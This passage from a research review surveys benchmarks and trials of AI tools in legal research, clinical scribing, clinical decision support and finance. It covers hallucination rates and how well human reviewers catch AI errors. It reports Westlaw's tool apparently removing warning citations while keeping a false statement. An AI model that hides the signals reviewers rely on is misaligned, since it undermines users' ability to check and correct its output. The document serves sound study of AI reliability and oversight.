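
On that rough assumption, length explains about half of the gap between the two products.

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could often infer what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a different concept. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause of Westlaw's hallucinations, contributing to 61% of them. In one answer, it cited a passage in which a court described a company's announcement about its users' intellectual property, and reported the announcement as the court's position. Better search might have prevented the first error but not the second. Inapplicable authority, such as an overruled case or one from the wrong court, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 23%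 of Westlaw's.

Westlaw also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and then removed any citation with a red flag. If so, the safeguard left the false statement in place but removed the citation that would have warned the lawyer.

The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which seems to conflict with Das and colleagues' later results on European law. The grading may explain part of the difference, because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct only on these questions.

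### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's research tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. The company objected that this product was not meant for researching primary law. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, tried one of the study's questions on Westlaw's tool, asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. The tool correctly answered that she had not.

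Critics were right that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product to compare with Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters granted access to Westlaw's AI tool for a retest. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as either Lexis+ AI or Ask Practical Law AI. It also gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI.

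Mike Dahn, who runs Westlaw's product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. The tests used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. He suggested that the study included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask. The researchers accept that they chose hard questions and were not estimating the average error rate in daily use, so both figures could be right. But outsiders cannot check the 90% figure, because only the company knows what its customers ask. Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten is inaccurate, which most people would not call "nearly zero".

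Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, later proposed the word "errors" instead of "hallucinations", since many people take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. His original remark also fits that narrow meaning, because he went on to say that users would not often see a made-up case or statute. Most of the Westlaw errors that the researchers describe are misreadings of real cases, so the study hardly contradicts him on fabrication, though it does contradict what a lawyer would probably have taken him to mean.

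LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. He also said it had released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April, after the test. Neither company responded with a dataset that outsiders could rerun.

### Smaller vendors, ChatGPT and lawyers

The next large comparison included neither company. *VLAIR* (2025), from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, evaluated ChatGPT and legal research tools from three smaller vendors, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions using any resource except generative AI. Large law firms helped write the 200 questions, one of which Vals AI later discarded because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, source quality 40% and presentation 10%.

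LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the legal tools averaged 80%, but the legal tools scored six points higher on average for their sources. This fits the earlier argument that vertical tools mainly add access to documents.

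These scores are not error rates, because an answer that reached the right conclusion despite minor misreadings of the law could still earn two of the three points for accuracy, and a short, correct answer could lose points for leaving things out. The lawyers scored 18% on a question about the Federal Trade Commission's power over nonprofits because they barely discussed the exceptions, which every AI product explained. But the lawyers had fewer zeros overall, which matters more than the average score to someone who must avoid serious mistakes, since a zero for accuracy meant no answer or a substantively wrong one.

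The choice of vendors probably also made the products look better. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so one that does badly can keep its results out of the report. Vendors that had signed up for legal research in its first study chose not to take part in this one, and Vals AI does not name them. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

Thomson Reuters has entered CoCounsel in other tests, and its *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* cites a Vals AI study in which CoCounsel beat other vendors' tools at tasks like summarising documents. But as of December 2026, no outside researcher appears to have published a test of CoCounsel's legal research.

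### Surveys of fifty states' laws

The newest independent test of the market leaders covers a narrower task, finding out how a rule varies between states. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey function of Protégé, the assistant in Lexis+ AI. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep collecting benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

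Westlaw's tool got 58% of the answers right and Lexis's got 64%. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. On whether a state may deduct food stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits, it wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, in some cases because it had misread a law about child support. Lexis's tool was right in 69% of its "yes" answers but found only 29% of the provisions, so a lawyer could easily assume that a state missing from its survey has no such law.

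The test was harder on the commercial tools than it needed to be. Westlaw accepts only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that came with each question. They also compared the products with STARA, a tool some of them had helped to develop. STARA scored 83%, which rose to 92% after they checked its apparent errors and found 135 provisions that the government lawyers had missed. They did not correct the other two scores this way. In a sample of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw, five turned out to be right. At that rate, a correction would raise Westlaw's score by about four points at most, still far below STARA's.

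### General-purpose models with search

A year after its comparison with lawyers, Vals AI published *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test with much stricter grading. It gave thirteen general-purpose models web search and a case-law database and asked them 413 questions written by practising lawyers. An answer passed only if it met every requirement the lawyers had set, about nine per question, and all its citations passed a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions, though it earned 85% of the available credit. Without search tools, it passed 8.7%.

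Many of the other 57% of its answers failed because they left out something a complete answer needed, such as a controlling case, so that figure is not a hallucination rate. Across all the models, 4.3% of answers met every legal requirement but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority named. The models did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities, passing 20% of the time compared with 30% on other questions.

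The tested models came out between February and June 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. A language model graded the answers, but it agreed with a panel of lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. On these results, a lawyer using the best model would have needed to add or correct something in more than half of its answers.

### Notes from ambient scribes

Tests of medical scribes can use the transcript of the visit as an answer key. Asgari and colleagues' rate of 1.47%, given earlier, was a share of sentences. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, counted whole notes instead. They took 142 consultations from British and American recordings and some scenarios of their own, ran them through three commercial scribes, and obtained 565 notes.

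An AI model searched each note for errors twelve times, proposed 13,678 candidates and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then compared each of these with the note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes). Many were duplicates, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

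The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. This could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin, which patients with a suspected heart attack often need. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug.

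The earlier calculation from a 1.5% error rate per sentence also gave about 31% of notes with an error, but the match is mostly coincidence because Fox and colleagues counted omissions, left out errors they considered minor, and tested different products.

Their most useful result is how much the figure depends on the reviewer. They took a fifth of the notes and compared four ways of judging the same candidate errors:

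| Reviewer | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject where defensible | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject where defensible | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third settling disagreements | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

The low figure is probably too low for practical purposes. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings that had survived AI review, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Either the AI reviewers were too strict about what counts as an error, or clinicians tend to accept whatever is flagged for them, and the study provides no way to determine which.

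The share of notes with an error was higher because the scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital would often supply the patient's name and the date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share falls to 24.8%.

Results in other medical tests also depend on who grades the notes and by what rules. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when graders counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. A hospital comparing two AI scribes therefore needs the same people to grade both sets of notes under the same rules.

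In the largest comparison with human note-takers, from the Veterans Health Administration, Reddy and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, April 2026) gave the same five primary-care cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from software, scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality. The study did not count errors. An older study casts some doubt on the rating scale, since two sets of scores for the same 220 emergency notes barely correlated. But the human notes are unlikely to have scored higher on every aspect by chance. Doctors also did better in a vendor's own study, where 20% of their notes contained hallucinations, compared with 31% of the notes from the vendor's scribe.

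### Harm from clinical advice

Some medical tools advise on what to do next, rather than recording what happened as scribes do. *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated how much each possible action, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, would help or harm the patient.

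The worst model's advice carried a risk of severe harm in about 22% of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. The best models gave safer advice than the generalist doctors in the study, by about ten percentage points.

### Questions about company filings

In banking, the standard early test was *FinanceBench* (Islam and colleagues, 2023), a set of 10,231 questions about public companies that can be answered from the companies' filings. The researchers checked models' answers to 150 of the questions by hand. GPT-4 Turbo with a search system answered 81% incorrectly or not at all. It got 79% right when the researchers put the relevant filing directly into the prompt, which shows that much of the problem was finding the right passage.

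Scores have since risen a great deal. The VERAFI system, described earlier, reached 94.7% on this benchmark in 2025. But the 150 questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) has 537 harder questions that require research across filings. OpenAI's o3 led at first with 46.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 60% in February 2026. Newer models have probably done better.

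A bank can draw only limited conclusions from these results, because private loan agreements lack the standard format of public filings and a compliance answer may depend on an exception in a rule. No independent test appears to cover a commercial banking assistant working on such agreements or compliance questions. These benchmarks also give no error rate for human analysts, so they cannot show whether a bank would make fewer mistakes with the software.

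### The comparison with human error

People make mistakes too, so a client who demands zero errors from software is holding it to a standard that no law firm has met. In several of these tests, people did worse than the software. Lawyers scored below every AI product in Vals AI's comparison. The Department of Labor's lawyers missed at least 135 provisions, so at least 8% of their 1,647 answers were wrong. STARA's corrected error rate was also about 8%, but it finished in days, while the lawyers took months.

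But software and people tend to make different errors. In the unemployment tables, the lawyers' known mistakes were provisions they had overlooked, while most of the errors by Westlaw's tool were laws it attributed to states that did not have them. A doctor who can't make out a patient's name will usually ask again or leave a gap, and is unlikely to accidentally record a physical examination after a phone call. Reviewers used to checking colleagues' work may not think to look for the errors software makes.

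Machine errors can be easier to detect than human ones, though some are harder. When Westlaw wrongly lists a law for a state, a lawyer can read the statute it cites, but when a person overlooks a law, there is no citation to check. For the same reason, Afane and colleagues could check STARA's false positives fairly easily but had no passage to examine for its omissions.

A citation helps only if someone reads the source. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools often produced reasonable-sounding text about cases that did not support it. In the defender's example, about temporary insanity in Missouri, the mistake became clear only on reading the case.

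Human errors are also easier to anticipate. A partner learns over time that one junior lawyer is careless with dates and another with quotations. It is hard to learn the weaknesses of a tool that gives different answers to the same question. In Afane and colleagues' test, Lexis+ AI changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

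The human baselines give good reason to use these tools as a second search, especially where the main danger is overlooking something, but little reason to check the output less.

### Updates, real questions and reviewers

A fixed test measures a product only as it was on the day of the test. *Hallucination-Free?* reports that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during data collection. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes, so they could record only the dates of the notes. Newer versions do not always hallucinate less. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

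Ideally, someone would repeat the test after each update, but good tests take a lot of work. Each question in *Legal Research Bench* took about four hours of lawyers' time, or roughly 1,650 hours for the whole set. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes fast. Reusing old questions takes less work, but entering them into a commercial product reveals them to the vendor, which could then fix those answers without improving the rest.

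Test questions may also differ from the ones professionals ask. Vals AI allowed no follow-up questions, although a lawyer who gets a vague answer would normally ask another. Real users might therefore get better results than the testers did. They might also get worse ones, since they leave out facts and make false assumptions, which a careful test writer would correct. A law firm can reduce this uncertainty by testing a tool on the firm's own closed cases, where the firm knows the answers.

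No fixed test measures how many errors the person who signs the work misses. If doctors caught 90% of the faulty notes in Fox and colleagues' sample, about 3% of all notes would still contain an important error; if they caught half, about 16% would. Fox and colleagues expect invented details to be easy to miss because they look plausible, but they did not measure what a signing doctor notices.

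## Trials of professionals working with the tools

Researchers test how many of a tool's errors trained people catch by giving lawyers, law students or doctors realistic work, providing an AI tool to some of them and grading the results. In the stronger trials, researchers assign the tool at random, so any difference in the results probably comes from the tool rather than from the kind of person who chose to use it. A few trials also plant errors in the AI's advice and count how often people follow the wrong advice. Most of the trials found that AI tools improve the average quality of the work, but those that examined wrong advice found that people accept much of it.

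### Law students with two kinds of tool

In an early trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave GPT-4 to randomly chosen law students (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Those students worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools. Vincent AI, built for legal work, searches legal sources and answers from them. OpenAI's o1-preview was a general-purpose "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. Two law firms and two law schools paid for the trial, and the vendors provided free access. The trial took place in October 2024, so both tools are now well out of date.

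After some training on the tools, each student did two assignments with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, the six assignments were typical of a lawyer's first two years and included an email to a client, a memo for a partner and a non-disclosure agreement. Graders who did not know which tool a student had used scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, the criteria listed in AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*.

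LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives these results from the preprint, compared with working without AI:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Gain in productivity | 38–115% | 34–140% |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

Quality rose on four of the six assignments, and students worked faster and more productively on five. The work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students analysed a single document they had been given. A tool that improves the writing but not the accuracy could make a reviewer's job harder, because clumsy writing is often a sign of an error.

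Work done with Vincent, the vertical tool, contained fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview, but the counts are small. The 127 students used each tool for about 254 assignments in total, so roughly 1% of those done with Vincent and 4% of those done with o1-preview contained a hallucination, if none contained two. If the tools were equally prone to leave hallucinations in the work, chance would split the 14 hallucinations at least this unevenly about one time in 17. Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that students working without AI made about as many hallucinations as those using Vincent.

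These errors remained after the students had finished checking. The students using o1-preview may have removed dozens of invented cases or none. The counts therefore depend on both how often the tool made errors and how often the students caught them, and the two cannot be separated. A firm with more careful or less careful reviewers would get a different result from the same software.

The published article differs from the preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* in a few details. The published abstract gives one range of productivity gains for the two tools together, 50–130%, while the preprint gave a separate range for each. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from Clio, which sells Vincent, puts the number of students in the published trial at 137, not 127. The main findings are the same in both versions, including that Vincent did not add hallucinations.

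### Does using AI early weaken later judgment?

People who let software do their reading may be less able to judge the result. Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested this with about 100 law students in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026). Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the experiment.

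The students first had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and write a memo setting out the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked without AI. Both groups then answered six multiple-choice questions with no AI and no sources. Next they spent up to an hour writing a second memo that applied the rule to new facts, again without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

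The students who started with Gemini wrote better first memos and finished them sooner. The researchers had predicted that these students would understand the law less well afterwards, but the students did no worse on the questions and wrote better second memos. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Schwarcz, reports that the results surprised the researchers. Students could look at their first memo while writing the second, so the Gemini group's advantage on the second memo may have come partly from having better notes rather than from understanding the law better.

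The hurried revision at the end went less well and often made the memo slightly worse. AI also tended to bring students closer to the average, improving the weakest work and sometimes harming the strongest. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or short of time, which is probably when many lawyers most want to use it. They acknowledge that a single session cannot show how years of relying on AI would affect a lawyer's skills.

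### A checker that reviews the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, clinicians make the decisions and a tool called AI Consult checks them in the background, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training plus an internship and handle everything from coughs to chronic disease.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reviews clinicians' notes as they write them. When a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as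 a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda had to adjust when the check ran and how readily it gave red alerts. In early tests it ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the rule for flagging those gaps to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

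In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The raters were strict, but the tool still failed to prevent most of the errors.

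The doctors still found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the tool's last signal on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% where it was red. For treatment, the figures were 34% and 68%.

The raters' agreement on whether a visit contained a diagnostic or treatment error was only modestly better than chance. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, so random disagreement would be more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. A more serious concern is that they judged care from the written record. A clinician whom the tool prompts to write down a symptom may look more careful without treating the patient any differently. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

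### The effect of active rollout

In the first month after installation, clinicians with AI Consult made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, differences small enough to be due to chance. About 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, although only the clinicians with AI Consult could see the warnings.

Penda then made the tool faster and began to promote it. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning from the warnings. Korom and colleagues credit the promotion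 for much of the improvement, though they did not test it separately from the technical changes or from simple practice.

Ranking clinicians by how often they satisfy the software's checks helps patients when the alerts are right, but it also rewards clinicians for following wrong ones. A hospital that copied the method would need to verify the quality of its alerts first.

### Whether patients got better

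A later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of doctors then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received the wrong prescription.

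Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment mattered because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. But the result was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a very large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

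A panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with the tool more highly than those of clinicians without it. This fits both the earlier study and the concern that better records do not always mean better health. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even better decisions may barely change the failure rate.

Some patients clearly benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Such cases are too rare to affect an average over a few thousand patients.

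Clinicians in the trial also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike the earlier rollout, this trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, which may be one reason the tool had so little effect on patients. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

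### Planting errors in the advice

The Kenyan clinicians were slow to accept a correction to a decision they had already made. Doctors who receive an AI answer while they are still deciding may be too quick to accept it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. A randomly chosen half was offered error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

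The doctors given error-free advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. First-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Because only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the effect on those cases must have been larger than these averages suggest. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the second group got about 62% of the flawed cases right (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), or 54% using the adjusted difference in first-choice diagnoses. On either estimate, the doctors resisted the bad advice more often than not, but they were wrong far more often than doctors with good advice.

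The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The AI's advice contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a good tool would make. This high error rate could exaggerate the harm, but it might also understate the harm per error, since doctors who notice one obvious mistake may trust the rest of the advice less.

### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

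In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied CORA, a retrieval system they built for skin disease that shows its sources. They asked 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. A doctor first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. The doctor rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

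Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions where CORA was right from those where it was wrong:

| | CORA was right (644 decisions) | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctor right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

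When CORA was wrong, the doctors ended up with the right answer only 34% of the time. They had done worse on these questions than on the others even before they saw the advice, probably because questions that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for doctors. A reviewer who is right 71% of the time overall may therefore catch far fewer than 71% of a tool's errors.

The citations seem to have strongly influenced whether doctors accepted CORA's wrong answers. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no cited passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. Opening the source of a misgrounded statement may therefore make a person more likely to believe it.

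The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive or unsupportive citations at random. A doctor who was already unsure may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to change their answer. The study also required the doctors to rate every passage and highlighted the relevant sentences for them. Doctors in a busy clinic may pay less attention to the sources.

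### Why published rates of automation bias look low

Two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue samples, reported much smaller effects. The pathologists' tools analyse images rather than write text, but the people using them face a similar problem.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found in a randomised trial that adopting the AI's error caused harm in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%).

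Both percentages are calculated over all cases, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The lung tool was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, so harm followed about 10% of its errors. The skin doctors abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 92 decisions (18%) where CORA was wrong. A hospital should ask for the rate among the AI's wrong answers, because the rate across all answers will look reassuring for any tool that is usually right, even if its users barely check it.

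### Causes and tested remedies

Fluent writing is a likely cause of missed errors. The Pakistani trial is consistent with this but does not prove it, because it did not compare fluent advice with badly written advice. CORA gives stronger support for apparent evidence as a possible cause, though it did not randomise the evidence either.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often pathologists gave up a correct judgment, but it seemed to push their resulting estimates further from the truth. The hurried revisions by Bednar's law students also suggest that people use AI worse when rushed. However, every student had the same 20 minutes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the deadline from the other effects of revising with AI.

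There is little direct evidence that beginners miss more errors than experienced professionals, although they seem likely to. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a teaching pilot with second-year medical students, notes that few studies have measured automation bias at that stage of training. The law trials used only students, so they cannot show how an experienced partner would have done with the same drafts.

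A common proposal is to have professionals decide before they see the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared deciding before and after seeing the AI's opinion. Doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources in either order. Deciding first leaves a record of what the doctor thought, which makes it possible to count harmful changes of mind. But it is not enough to prevent them, because the doctors using CORA had already committed to an answer and still gave up a correct one in 17 of 48 cases.

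Explanations have not solved the problem either, and they may repeat the mistakes of the system that produces them. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. Another study found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

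Training is harder to assess because the trial of Pakistani doctors had no untrained group. Their 20-hour course did not fully protect them, but it may still have helped. Chanda and colleagues suggest other remedies but did not test them, such as a warning when the search found little, a label showing whether a source proves the answer or only shares its subject, and a required check before a doctor changes their mind. Penda's coaching has the best evidence of any remedy, but it addressed clinicians' habit of ignoring good advice, and the habit of following bad advice would need a different remedy.

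### The missing trials in banking

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial that measures how many AI errors bank analysts, financial advisers or compliance staff catch. The medical results give banks reason to be cautious, but they are a poor guide to how many errors bank staff would catch. An analyst checking a covenant can usually compare it with the wording of the loan agreement, whereas a doctor often has to judge an uncertain diagnosis. But an analyst with fifty files to approve may not open the agreement.

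A bank could turn the planted-error check suggested earlier into such a trial by randomly assigning analysts to different checking procedures. If the true catch rate were about 80%, the bank would need roughly 250 planted errors to measure it to within five percentage points. At the 2% rate of serious errors in the earlier example, it would have to examine about 12,500 drafts by hand to find that many without planting them. The bank would have to keep planted errors out of real lending decisions, but that is easier than examining so many drafts.

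### Is human review a dependable safeguard?

Many safety plans for AI rely on a qualified person to catch the software's mistakes. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently does better than doctors alone, it also does better than doctors working with AI, so human oversight could make care worse.

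*AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and did not automatically do better than the model. In the CORA study, CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), while doctors using it were right in 608. The doctors corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but were wrong in 67 decisions where it had been right.

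Defenders of review can reply that most organisations are not considering using AI alone. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz argues for comparing lawyers who use AI with comparable lawyers who don't. The tools do well by that standard. Doctors using CORA were about 12 percentage points more accurate than they had been alone, and law students using Vincent worked faster and better without adding hallucinations. These results are a good argument for giving professionals the tools, but a much weaker one for relying on professionals to catch the tools' errors, as a near-zero target requires.

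The exam-style trials are also unfair to human reviewers because a written question gives the doctor and the software the same information. In a clinic, the doctor can examine the patient, ask another question or notice that someone looks much sicker than the notes suggest. The *JAMA* argument is strongest for narrow tasks where the software has all the relevant facts, and considerably weaker where the person knows something it does not.

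How well review works also depends on the type of error. At a catch rate of 34%, the firm in the earlier example, with 200 serious errors in 10,000 documents, would send out 132 of them, compared with 20 at a catch rate of 90%. But the doctors in the CORA study were told not to consult textbooks, colleagues or other outside sources, so they had only their own knowledge and the passages that CORA had chosen. Review is probably dependable for errors that a quick independent lookup can expose, such as an invented case, if someone does the lookup. The trials give little reason to expect a catch rate near 90% for plausible misreadings of real sources.

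## Records of real use in courts and clinics

In everyday work nobody plants errors or grades every answer, so the public learns of a missed mistake only if someone finds and reports it. Judges do so fairly often, because anyone can look up a citation and most court decisions are public. Hospitals occasionally study their own notes and publish the results, while banks publish very little. The evidence is therefore much better for law than for medicine, and weakest for banking.

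### Mata v. Avianca and the database

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, made the problem famous. The passenger's lawyers said they used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

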